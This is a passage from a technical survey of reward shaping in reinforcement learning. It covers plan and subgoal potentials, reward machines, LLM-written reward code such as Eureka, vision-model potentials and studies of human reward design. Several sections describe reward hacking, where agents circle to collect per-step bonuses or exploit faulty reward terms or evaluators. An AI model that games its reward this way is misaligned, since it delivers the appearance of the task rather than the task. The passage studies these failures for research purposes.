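Most of PGPO's gains over HGPO are small, and it did worse on household tasks in new rooms. The signal also needed careful weighting. PGPO reduces the signal's weight as the agent's success rate on a task rises. With a constant weight, the smaller model completed 87.6% of household tasks in rooms it had seen, compared with 89.7% without the signal.

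### Proofs that a computer can check

Each step of a mathematical proof can be checked more reliably when the proof is written in the Lean language. Lean verifies whole proofs and also reports errors in individual steps, called tactics. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses both results as rewards. Every tactic in a correct proof receives a reward of 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error receive −0.05, and those from the error onwards receive −0.1.

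The program subtracts the fraction of correct proofs in a group of four attempts from each tactic's score and applies the result to the tactic's first token. If one of the four attempts is correct, its tactics get 0.75, while tactics in the failed proofs get −0.30 before the first error and −0.35 after it. Every token in a proof also gets the same signal for whether the whole proof was correct.

Kim and Yun trained STP-Lean, a model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on two sets of problems. The table shows the percentage it solved with up to 64 attempts per problem.

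| Training signal | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Whole proof only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |

The combination helped on MiniF2F, but on ProofNet it helped only with 32 attempts. The learner doesn't add up the rewards of later tactics. When Kim and Yun had it do so, the result on MiniF2F fell to 57.5%.

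Kim and Yun explain their rewards with an ideal potential, the probability that the proof so far can still lead to a valid one. It would rise with each sound tactic and drop to zero at the first error. They also show that the rewards along any single proof can be written as differences in some potential, but that is true of any list of numbers. A real potential has to give the same value to the same partial proof every time, whereas here the same opening tactic earns 1 if the rest of the proof works and −0.05 if it doesn't. They therefore claim no guarantee about the best policy.

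A tactic can also pass Lean's check without being useful. On a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the trained model substituted nine pairs of numbers into the given equation, simplified the results and then called an automatic solver that couldn't handle the problem. Only the solver call received the larger penalty, because every earlier step was valid, even though none brought the proof closer to completion.

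## How are rules, plans and task descriptions turned into shaping rewards?

People can praise or compare an agent's behaviour only after the agent has acted, but they can write down declarative knowledge in advance, for example that a locked door needs a key of the same colour. Declarative knowledge also includes rules of thumb. *A Survey of Knowledge-based Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Zhang and Sridharan, 2020) gives the example that most books are in the library but cookbooks are in the kitchen.

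Turning rules, plans and task descriptions into a shaping reward usually takes three steps. First, someone writes the knowledge in a form that a program can process. Next, a program links the symbols in it to what the agent observes, so that "has the key" becomes true when the agent picks up the key. Finally, a potential function measures the agent's progress. Many methods assume that the second step is already done, although it is often the hardest outside a simulation.

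### Following a symbolic plan

Many planning programs describe actions in the style of STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which lists what must be true before each action and what changes afterwards. In the DoorKey grid, the agent needs the key to open the door, and afterwards the door is open. A planner can use such descriptions to work out that the agent should fetch the key, open the door and then go to the goal. The planner doesn't track the agent's exact position, so it has far fewer possibilities to search than the learner does.

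In 2008, Grześ and Kudenko turned plans of this kind into potentials that rise with each completed step. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the potential is 0 at the start, 0.3 once the agent has the key and 0.6 once the door is open. Picking up the key gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.3 − 0 = 0.297, and opening the door gives 0.294. Dropping the key before opening the door gives −0.3, so the agent can't profit by picking it up again and again. Reaching the goal gives −0.6, because the terminal potential is zero, but the agent also gets the task reward of 1.

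This method rewards progress along the best path of the plan, whereas an older alternative calculates a value for every state of a simplified task. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, following the plan guides agents more effectively. *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (2021) mentions an application to the strategy game StarCraft. In *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Devlin and Kudenko extended the approach to several agents, which can follow a joint plan or individual ones. Individual plans may conflict, for instance if two agents set out to fetch the only key.

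The designer doesn't always need a finished plan. *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021) derives the potential from planning heuristics, which estimate the remaining distance to the goal from the action descriptions alone. One common heuristic counts the actions the agent would need if no action could undo the effects of another. The method discounts this estimate before using it as a potential, so if each action gives a reward of −1 and γ is 0.99, a state 50 actions from the goal has a potential of about −39.5 instead of −50.

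### Subgoals from people without technical training

Writing action descriptions takes some training, but most people can name a few places the agent should pass through. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, asked ten people to mark two subgoals each in a four-room grid and in a pinball maze. Five others described in words how a robot arm should pick up an object and put it somewhere else. All five gave the same two subgoals, reaching a position to grasp the object and then grasping it.

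The potential is η times the number of subgoals the agent has reached in the right order, where η is a constant. It stays up after the agent moves on, so it depends on where the agent has been as well as where it is. Okudo and Yamada proved that potentials based on the agent's history also preserve the best policy. (Adding the number of completed subgoals to the state gives the same result.)

They compared this with a naive potential that is η at a subgoal and 0 elsewhere. It rewards the agent for arriving at a subgoal and takes the reward back as soon as the agent leaves. The table shows how long the agent took to reach 50 steps per episode in the four rooms, 1,000 steps in pinball and a 60% success rate with the robot arm. The first two columns are in episodes and the last is in epochs, which are longer blocks of training.

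| Shaping | Four rooms | Pinball | Robot arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.9 | 101 | 110 |
| People's subgoals | 35.9 | 63.7 | 75.1 |
| Random subgoals | 37.7 | 72.4 | 175 |
| People's subgoals, naive potential | 376 | 92.0 | 189 |

The same advice helped or hindered learning depending on the potential function. With the naive potential function, agents learned more slowly than without shaping in two of the three tasks.

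The evidence that people chose good subgoals is weaker. In the two mazes, random subgoals worked almost as well as people's. About 65% of the random subgoals in the four rooms lay on a best route, compared with about 20% in pinball and none for the robot arm. People's subgoals clearly beat random ones only with the robot arm, and even there the improvement over no shaping was not statistically significant.

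The results also depended heavily on η. Okudo and Yamada chose it by testing several values for the two mazes, and the best value in both was a hundredth of the goal reward. A value equal to the goal reward could slow learning in the four rooms. Their published algorithm doesn't reset the potential to zero at the goal, so a large η could also change the best policy. If the goal reward is 1 and η is 0.01, completing two subgoals adds about 0.02, which isn't quite enough to justify a detour of two moves. If η is 1, completing them adds almost 2, enough to justify a detour of 100 moves.

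### Formulas and reward machines

Temporal logic can express rules that a list of subgoals can't, such as "never step on a decoration", because it adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A designer might write a formula that requires the agent to eventually get coffee, then eventually reach the office, and always avoid the decorations. Software translates the formula into an automaton, a set of stages connected by the events that lead from one to another.

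The automaton then provides the potential. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* (2022) bases it on the shortest path that could still satisfy the formula. *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Motion Planning with Temporal Logic* (2021) addresses tasks that give no reward until the agent reaches certain final stages. Its potential depends on whether the agent has already visited a stage in the current round, which encourages the agent to visit new ones.

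A reward machine is a similar automaton that also sets the task reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, observe that someone has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. In their example, an agent in an office grid must fetch coffee and deliver it without stepping on a decoration. A labelling function detects events such as "at the coffee machine", and the reward machine changes state when a relevant event occurs.

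The agent receives both its position and the machine's state. Position alone does not determine the reward, because reaching the office earns 1 with coffee and nothing without it.

### The coffee task in numbers

To calculate the potentials, Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the reward machine as a tiny task of its own, in which the agent can make any event happen at will. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

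- With coffee, the agent can deliver it immediately, so the value is 1.
- Without coffee, the agent needs one event to get it and another to deliver it, so the value is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
- After the episode ends, the value is 0.

They then use the negative of the value as the potential, which gives −0.9 without coffee, −1 with coffee and 0 at the end. The table shows the resulting shaping rewards and what they would be with the opposite sign.

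| What happens | Task reward | Shaping reward, potential = −value | Shaping reward, potential = value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No coffee yet, no event | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Agent picks up coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent has coffee, no event | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Agent delivers coffee | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Agent breaks a decoration, no coffee | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Agent breaks a decoration, with coffee | 0 | 1 | −1 |

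An agent that waits forever gets the same discounted return, 0.9, whether or not it picks up the coffee first. Without coffee, each wait earns 0.09, so the return is 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. Picking up the coffee earns 0 and each later wait earns 0.1, so the return is 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that the higher reward for waiting with coffee gives the agent an incentive to get it, but the 0 earned for picking it up cancels that advantage.

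The agent also earns 0.9 or 1 for breaking a decoration, a problem that the paper acknowledges. This problem has the same cause as the early deaths in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava grids.

Shaping nevertheless sped up ordinary Q-learning in the office grid and in a larger grid modelled on Minecraft, probably because all action values started at 2, although no policy can earn more than 1. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the negative potentials have the same effect as lowering those starting values to 1.1 when the agent has no coffee and 1 when it does. The agent then spends less time correcting estimates that are far too high.

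If the action values started at 0, the positive sign would make more sense, because using it would be equivalent to starting them at 0.9 and 1. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the positive sign also works in practice and gives shaping rewards that are easier to interpret. With it, the shaping rewards for each completed stage add up to 0, and the agent gets a negative reward for waiting or breaking a decoration.

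With either sign, every move within a stage earns the same shaping reward unless it triggers an event, so the reward machine does not help the agent find the coffee. In an environment where the agent had to touch moving coloured balls in a given order, shaping made every method worse when one network learned all ten tasks.

Toro Icarte and colleagues got larger gains by using the same knowledge to generate imagined experience. If the agent walks into the office without coffee, the program can work out from the reward machine that the same move with coffee would have earned a reward of 1, and it adds this imagined experience to the training data. The agent can then learn the way to the office before it has ever found the coffee machine. This method clearly outperformed ordinary Q-learning in both grids, and adding shaping improved it further.

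### A logic planner as reward model

In *Learning from Less*, Ye, Arenz and Kersting (2025) combine a symbolic planner with a neural-network technique. Their system, Dylan, uses degrees of truth between 0 and 1 instead of just true and false, so training can adjust the weight it gives each planning rule. The language model GPT-4o drafted the rules of the game, and people checked and corrected them.

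Dylan estimates how likely each plan is to reach the goal and selects the best one. The agent then gets a bonus each time it completes the next step of that plan:

bonus = λ − (steps taken / steps allowed), or 0 if this is negative

The constant λ sets the size of the bonus. The agent gets no bonus for steps it completes out of order, and it gets a bonus for each step only once, so it can't collect more by repeating steps in a loop.

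Ye and colleagues tested Dylan on a version of DoorKey with two routes to the goal. The agent could walk through an open blue door, or fetch a red key and unlock a red door. On a 12 × 12 grid, both algorithms they tried learned faster with Dylan's bonuses. On a 16 × 16 grid, PPO failed without the bonuses and succeeded with them. They ran each condition only three times, but the difference on the larger grid was substantial.

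Dylan's bonuses are not potential-based, and they can change the best policy. Suppose λ is 1, the limit is 100 steps, and Dylan selects the route with the red key. An agent that completes the plan's three steps after 10, 20 and 30 moves earns bonuses of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, a total of 2.4. An agent that walks through the open blue door may need only 15 moves, but it gets no bonuses and a task reward of at most 1, so the best policy under the shaped reward takes the longer route.

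A second version gives the agent an extra reward at every step based on the probability of all the plans together. Ye and colleagues subtract a constant to keep this reward negative, which avoids survival bias but risks termination bias in tasks where the agent can die. The agent learned slightly faster with this version on an 8 × 8 grid.

Dylan also relies on the game for facts such as "the agent has the red key". A robot would have to work these out from camera images, and would sometimes get them wrong.

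### When the sensors are unreliable

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, show how misleading even a good sensor can be. Two of the 108 cells in their office grid have coffee, and a coffee sensor gives the correct reading 99% of the time. If it reports coffee, the probability that the agent has really found some is only

(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) = 65%

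False alarms are common because so few cells have coffee. The program therefore keeps a belief, a probability for each state of the reward machine. After this report, the belief is 65% for "has coffee" and 35% for "no coffee yet".

The potential is the average over these possibilities. Parac and colleagues set each state's potential to the number of states in the machine minus the number of transitions still needed for success. If this gives 2 without coffee and 3 with it, the average after the sensor report is 0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 3 = 2.65. With γ = 0.99, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 2.65 − 2, or about 0.62. An agent certain it had coffee would get 0.97.

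Prob-IRM also learns the reward machine itself. It generates ten possible versions of each episode from the uncertain record, then searches for a simple machine that explains most of them. The agent always observes whether an episode succeeded or failed. If the machine's estimates disagree too much with these outcomes, Prob-IRM learns a new machine and restarts the agent's training.

The main tests varied the reliability of the sensor for the first required event, so that its reports were correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. In three office tasks, Prob-IRM eventually did about as well as agents with a hand-written reward machine, except on the hardest task with the least reliable sensor. It took longer because it first had to learn the machine. An earlier method that assumes perfect sensors did well without noise but much worse with it. An agent with memory but no reward machine didn't reliably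 solve any of the office tasks.

In the coffee task, the learned machine even did better than the hand-written one when every relevant sensor was unreliable. With the hand-written machine, small chances of a false "coffee" followed by a false "office" add up over a long episode, until the program wrongly registers the task as finished and ends the episode. These chances add up more slowly with the learned machine.

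When reports were correct 80% of the time, agents did well if they had to visit up to three places in order, began to struggle with four and mostly failed with five. Five such reports are all correct only about a third of the time, so the program has few reliable examples to learn from.

Shaping itself had a modest effect. On the coffee task, agents without it learned more slowly but eventually performed almost as well. The potentials don't meet the conditions for policy invariance, because success has a higher potential than any other state and failure has a very low one. This encourages the agent to succeed and avoid failure, but could make it more cautious than the task requires.

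### When the knowledge is wrong

An expert's plan may be wrong, but *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that it still preserves the ranking of policies if terminal potentials are zero. Suppose the door in DoorKey is already unlocked, but the plan still includes fetching the key. The agent earns 0.297 for the key and may at first learn to fetch it every time. But it loses this bonus by the end of the episode, so with enough experience it learns to walk straight through the door. With bonuses like Dylan's, the same mistake could make the detour permanently worthwhile.

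A wrong plan can do serious harm even when the harm is temporary. In *Overcoming Erroneous Domain Knowledge in Plan-Based Reward Shaping*, Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko note that agents with a wrong plan take longer to learn the best policy. In some earlier cases, the agents would have done better to ignore the plan, although only part of it was wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, describe plan-based shaping as robust to such errors. Both accounts can be true, because the damage depends on the error. An unnecessary step sends the agent on a detour, but if the plan requires a key that doesn't exist, the agent can never complete that step or earn a bonus for the ones after it.

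Efthymiadis and colleagues therefore let the agent revise the plan during learning. For example, if the agent has searched the grid and never found the key, it can stop assuming the key is there and plan again. In *Knowledge Revision for Reinforcement Learning with Abstract MDPs*, Efthymiadis and Kudenko extended the idea to shaping based on a simplified model of the task. They consider it unrealistic to assume that the designer's knowledge is always correct, and report that agents quickly found and corrected errors in earlier work with plans.

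Revision works because the agent can check the plan against the task reward. It has no such check for knowledge that defines the task. Suppose a designer forgets to mention the decorations. If they are missing only from the plan, the task reward still penalises the agent for breaking them, and it learns to walk around them. If they are missing from the reward machine that sets the task reward, the best policy includes trampling them whenever that saves time, and further training won't correct this.

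A reward machine often both defines the task through its rewards and guides the agent through its potentials. In Prob-IRM, even the agent's main reward depends on the machine's probability estimates. If false sensor reports raise the estimated probability of success from 0 to 0.3, the agent receives a reward of 0.3 without having delivered anything. The program can detect that such a machine is wrong only because it also gets a reliable report of how each episode ended.

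## Can language and vision models design the shaping reward?

Dylan used a language model only to draft its rules. Other systems rely more heavily on a model and follow two main designs. In one, a language model writes the reward as program code, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the training results. In the other, a model compares states or images of the task, and a program turns these comparisons into a potential. A mistake in reward code can change which policy is best, whereas a mistake in a potential should only slow learning.

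### Eureka and the search over reward code

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach that later work on generating reward code followed. It needs a description of the task, the part of the simulator's source code that lists its variables, and a fitness function that scores a trained policy. The fitness function can be sparse because the agent never trains on it.

In each round, the language model GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions. PPO trains a policy on each one, and the fitness function scores the policies. GPT-4 then receives the best reward function, with a record of how each of its terms and the fitness score changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. A search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for a total of up to 400 training runs. The record helps because a fitness score alone doesn't show which term failed. Without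 the record, the average score fell by 28.6% on one set of tasks.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks and report that it outperformed rewards written by experts on 83% of them. That figure seems to include ties, since Eureka matched or beat the experts on 24 of the 29 tasks: all 9 in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other. The learner's settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which favoured the experts. But Eureka chose its rewards using the same fitness function that was later used to measure its success.

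An example in the paper shows why such code needs careful reading. A robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first version of the reward added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so the hand earned more by keeping its fingers away. A revision corrected this and added a penalty for spinning the object faster than 0.5:

penalty = 0.2 × exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5))

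At a speed of 0.6 the penalty is about 0.12, but at 1.5 it is only 0.001, so the hand can avoid it by spinning the object faster. Ma and colleagues present this term as an example of how Eureka improves a reward. The function may still train a good policy, because the search keeps reward functions that score well even if some of their terms don't make sense.

The fitness function can also miss what people want. In another test, a person described in words how a simulated humanoid should change its running. The revised reward produced a slightly slower but more stable gait, which most of 20 viewers preferred.

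Eureka also did better when it started from a human-written reward, even a poor one. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are worse at combining them. *EvoNav* (2026), a system for robot navigation, also starts from a simplified version of an existing reward.

Strictly speaking, Eureka replaces the task reward instead of shaping it. Bahrpeyma notes that Eureka selects rewards by measured performance and that no theorem guarantees these rewards preserve the best policy.

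### What later systems changed

Many later systems keep Eureka's loop but search differently. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges candidate reward functions in a tree and develops the promising branches. *R²E* (2026) gives the language model different roles to balance new ideas against refinements of good ones. *MLREF* (2026) reuses parts of reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes an extension that makes a quarter of each batch by inserting a term from one saved reward into another, without calling the language model.

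Searching for a reward takes a lot of compute because each candidate needs its own training run. Some systems therefore start training each new policy from the best one so far. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids reinforcement learning by having a model rewrite the robot's control program after each attempt. This takes less compute but can give lower peak performance.

Other systems give the language model more information about what went wrong. Eureka's model receives only numbers, which may not be enough to distinguish a robot that missed a handle from one that lost its grip. *RDA* (2026) analyses images of the attempt to find out which part of the task failed.

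Some systems no longer need a person to write the fitness function. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses a small Eureka-style search with GPT-6 Astra as a baseline. The AI agent built both the simulated task and its evaluator before the search began. This saves more work, but if the evaluator contains a mistake, the search will favour rewards that exploit it.

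### How model-written rewards fail

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) treated reward design as debugging. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, to write rewards for nine MiniGrid tasks and four simulated robot tasks. In the MiniGrid tasks, the code adds bonuses to the task reward, so this is strictly shaping, though not potential-based.

They found two common failures and a rarer one:

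- Reward flooding means that small payments at every step drown out the reward for finishing. One function for an 8 × 8 DoorKey grid paid 0.02 for each step forward. The agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time.
- The model can misunderstand the program it is writing for, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for actions.
- Bonuses are occasionally too small to guide the agent, although this is hard to distinguish from a learner that fails for other reasons.

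To repair a reward, the program first trains an agent on it for 500 episodes. If the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the program warns of reward hacking. If the average is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. Haiku receives its old code, the results, any warnings and a list of common mistakes, and writes a new version. After up to three revisions, a new agent trains for 3,000 episodes.

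In one DoorKey run, the first version of the reward function rewarded the agent for every step on which it held the key, and 29% of trial episodes succeeded. Two revisions raised this to 67% and then 78%. The final function gave no reward for holding the key, and the agent trained on it reached 99%.

The table gives average success rates over ten runs, in per cent.

| Task | No shaping | First version | After revision | Hand-written |
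| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

Revision helped a great deal on DoorKey and KeyCorridor, but on LavaGap and FourRooms the agents did best without any shaping.

Comparing the first and revised versions isn't quite fair, because Haiku received the list of common mistakes only when revising. When it revised with the results alone, success was 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. With the results and the list but no warnings, success was 87.6% and 70.7%.

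Wang and colleagues then gave three models the list and a full description of the interface from the start. Each cell shows the success rate before and after revision.

| Model | DoorKey, 8 × 8 | KeyCorridor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2; 94.6 | 52.1; 46.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1; 99.9 | 84.2; 99.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5; 99.6 | 62.7; 77.9 |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A small Eureka-like search with Haiku, using the same number of model calls and training episodes but no warnings, reached 98.4% and 61.7%. Much of the gain in the first table therefore probably came from the list of mistakes, which takes almost no effort to include in the first request.

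The warnings can also do harm. Two of the robot tasks reward running and have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and warned of reward hacking in every round. Haiku responded by removing useful terms from the reward. On one of them, the one-legged hopper, the revised reward led to an average return of 525, compared with 882 for an agent trained without shaping for the same number of episodes. Wang and colleagues replaced the faulty check, which stopped the false alarms but didn't clearly improve the results.

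### From image comparisons to a potential

Müller and Kudenko used the second design in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (June 2026). Their system, VLM-PBRS, needs a sparse task reward, a camera view and a short description of the goal, such as "Open a drawer." In a simulated kitchen, they also had to specify which burner to turn on and where the light switch was, and they added general instructions for comparing images.

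Every 4,000 steps, the program picks 20 random pairs of images from the agent's attempts. For each pair, a small vision-language model describes what the two images have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal, then selects the one closer to the goal. This produces about 5,000 comparisons over a million steps.

A neural network learns a score r(s) for each image from these choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The potential is

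Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−r(s)))

and zero in terminal states. If moving the gripper to the handle raises the score from 0 to 2, the potential rises from 0.45 to about 0.79. With γ = 0.99, the agent earns 0.99 × 0.79 − 0.45, or about 0.33, and moving back costs it about 0.35. The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1, so reaching a goal that ends the episode still earns a positive reward.

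Müller and Kudenko tested the system on seven robot-arm tasks. Four came from the Meta-World benchmark (opening a door, a window and a drawer, and pressing a button), and three from Franka Kitchen (opening a microwave, flipping a light switch and turning on a burner). The agent received 1 for each step with the object in its goal position and 0 otherwise. They ran each method five times and compared VLM-PBRS with three baselines:

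- the sparse reward alone
- a hand-written dense reward that used exact positions
- RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the learned score directly as a reward, here added to the sparse reward

With the sparse reward alone, many runs never reached the goal. VLM-PBRS learned faster on average in every task. In the button and window tasks, all its runs came close to the best policy within 200,000 steps, and in the button task it beat the hand-written reward. It learned more slowly and less reliably in the kitchen tasks. RL-VLM-F did about as well on the window and the microwave, but it interfered with learning in the button, burner and light-switch tasks. Both methods learn from image comparisons, so these results support using such judgements as a potential instead of a direct bonus.

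The models' judgements were often wrong. The kitchen model chose correctly in 60% to 75% of its comparisons. The Meta-World model was correct 59% of the time for the button and 55% for the window, but only about 48% for the drawer and door, where always choosing the same image would have scored 49.5%. It chose whichever image came second at least 80% of the time. VLM-PBRS still did slightly better than the sparse reward on the drawer and door, so some of its benefit may come from more varied exploration rather than from task information in the model's judgements.

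To test the effect of errors, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that had access to the right answers but gave a fixed share of wrong ones. Agents learned the door task faster when the labels were more accurate. When most labels were wrong, agents tended to do worse at first than agents trained without shaping, but they still learned the task even when every label was wrong.

The formal guarantee is less certain. VLM-PBRS keeps changing its potential and recalculates the shaping rewards in its replay buffer each time. Bahrpeyma could not confirm from the paper's description that the guarantee still holds under these changes. It is unclear whether the program updates both terms of each stored reward, as it must. Even if it does, the learner faces a series of different shaped tasks. A designer could avoid this by freezing the potential partway through training, after which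 the 1999 theorem applies directly.

### Advice in the value estimates

*From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping* (Wu, 2024) uses GPT-4o to guide the agent's value estimates and leaves the reward unchanged. GPT-4o writes code that lists state-action pairs, with positive values for helpful actions and zero or negative values for unhelpful ones. After 5,000 steps of exploration, the method trains the agent's value network on this list and pushes its policy towards the helpful actions. The agent then learns from the task reward as usual, so GPT-4o's values work much like starting estimates.

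Wu reports that Q-shaping improved learning speed by an average of 16.87% across 20 tasks, compared with the best ordinary learner for each task. On four robot-arm tasks, its peak performance was 253.80% higher than that of the best method using model-written rewards. But Wu limited Eureka to one round, so it never revised its code. Wu also trained 20 Q-shaping agents and dropped the weaker 10 early on. This selection doesn't explain the whole gain, because without it Q-shaping still reached the target on all four robot-arm tasks, while the same learner without advice failed on three.

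The proof behind Wu's claim of guaranteed optimality concerns only the best policy for the data the agent has collected. If bad advice keeps the agent from ever trying the best action, the data won't show how good that action is.

RF-Agent, MLREF and R²E keep the language model's advice in the reward. VLM-PBRS is closer to Wu's idea, since a potential also works like a set of starting estimates.

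### Checking rewards that nobody wrote

All these systems spare people the work of turning knowledge into numbers, but someone still has to check whether the numbers are right, and automatic code checks aren't enough. In the comparison of three models, every first and final reward function passed checks for syntax and correct use of the interface, yet Haiku's first versions led to only 52% success on KeyCorridor.

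One good result also doesn't show that the next function from the same model will work. Wang and colleagues trained agents on five functions with five random seeds each, and the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation on DoorKey, with a wide uncertainty range of 66% to 100%. A designer therefore has to check each function separately.

An agent that walks in circles and moves forward on three steps out of four earns 0.02 × 0.75 / (1 − 0.99) = 1.5 from the faulty DoorKey function, while reaching the goal earns at most 1. A program could look for such loops before training, with little computation. Bahrpeyma suggests automated checks of this kind, along with searches for counterexamples and tests on a measure that the system didn't use to choose the reward.

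A language model could also write the potential instead of the reward, with a fixed program calculating γΦ(s') − Φ(s). This would allow a Eureka-style search for whatever makes learning fastest, without the risk that a faulty term changes the best policy. Bahrpeyma found no method that both selects its shaping reward by measured performance and exactly preserves the best policy, but knows of no theoretical reason why a method couldn't do both. People would still have to check the task reward, because shaping with a potential doesn't correct faults in it.

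## How much human effort does each source of guidance take, and which works best?

Papers on shaping usually report how much training an agent needed, but rarely how long a person worked on the reward. Rosenfeld, Cohen, Taylor and Kraus looked at both in *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*. Their 51 participants tried to speed up an agent's learning in three games. Forty-eight were computer science students who could program but had very little experience with reinforcement learning, and the other three were expert programmers who had worked with it before.

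### What students built in 45 minutes

The students wrote up to three kinds of code:

- A state abstraction groups states together, so that the agent learns one set of values for the whole group.
- A shaping function adds rewards, usually for progress.
- A similarity function gives a number from 0 to 1 for how alike two state-action pairs are. When the agent updates one pair, it also updates similar pairs by a smaller amount.

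In a soccer game, for example, a student might give a position and its mirror image a similarity of 0.5. If the agent raises its estimate for moving up in the first position by 0.2, it also raises its estimate for moving down in the mirror image by 0.1.

Students had 45 minutes for each design, with a week between sessions, and could test their code as often as they liked. The first 16 worked on two-player soccer on an 8 × 8 grid. Their code already included a potential-based shaping reward, so they wrote only an abstraction and a similarity function. During training, the basic learner won 60.8% of its test games on average. Agents with the students' similarity functions won 68.2%, and agents with their abstractions won 42.7%. Four of the 16 similarity functions and 13 of the 16 abstractions failed to beat the basic learner during training.

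The other 32 students wrote all three kinds of code, half of them for the game Pursuit and half for a version of Super Mario. In Pursuit, two predators chase a prey across a 20 × 20 grid. The researchers also combined each student's shaping and similarity functions in one agent. The table gives the average number of turns the predators needed to catch the prey, and the number of designs that did not beat the basic learner during training or at the end.

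| Design | Turns during training | Turns after training | Designs that never beat the basic learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (basic learner) | 144 | 36.1 | |
| Abstraction | 131.7 | 54.9 | 5 of 16 |
| Similarity | 110.1 | 33.0 | 2 of 16 |
| Shaping | 44.7 | 25.5 | 1 of 16 |
| Shaping and similarity | 37.3 | 28.6 | 2 of 16 |

Shaping cut the number of turns during training by more than two-thirds and took little thought. Fourteen of the 16 shaping functions simply encouraged moves towards the prey. On a standard workload questionnaire, mental demand averaged 44 for shaping, 60 for abstraction and 71 for similarity.

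The flawed designs performed 4 to 120 times worse than the basic learner, which is far worse than the table suggests. The table's averages seem to leave them out. At four times the basic learner's 144 turns, the one flawed shaping function would have needed 576 turns. For all 16 shaping functions to average 44.7 turns, the other 15 would have had to average about 9, fewer than they needed even after training.

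In Mario, 34 of the 48 designs made learning worse, including 11 of the 16 shaping functions. A reward for moving right, the obvious idea, sends Mario into gaps and enemies. Each test also took up to half a minute instead of a few seconds, so students spent part of their 45 minutes waiting. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that the time limit caused most of the failures, but they didn't test a longer limit with students.

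The three experts had no time limit, and each worked on one game. A design took about 30 minutes for soccer, 3 hours for Pursuit, and 2 to 2.5 hours for Mario. In soccer and Pursuit, every expert design beat the basic learner, and the combination of shaping and similarity learned fastest. In Mario, the combination did no better than shaping alone. With one expert per game, we can't separate the expert's skill from the difficulty of the game.

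More work on the shaping function didn't help the experts much. The Pursuit expert tried about a dozen functions, and the first was the best. The Mario expert's best function was the first or second, and later ones were worse.

The Pursuit expert's shaping reward was also tiny, at plus or minus 10⁻²². It is too small to outweigh the 1 point for catching the prey, but while all the agent's estimates are equal, it makes a move towards the prey look best. It therefore acts as a tie-breaker, and the designer doesn't have to balance it against the task reward.

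### Trial and error by experienced designers

These experts worked by trial and error, as most designers do. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward function this way.

Booth and colleagues studied the practice in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at any step when it doesn't eat, and it can't eat while thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for this task has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

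They first checked whether a reward that suits one learner also suits another. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores. Identical rankings have a correlation of 1, and unrelated rankings have a correlation of about 0. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, and the rankings for two learning rates had a correlation of 0.11.

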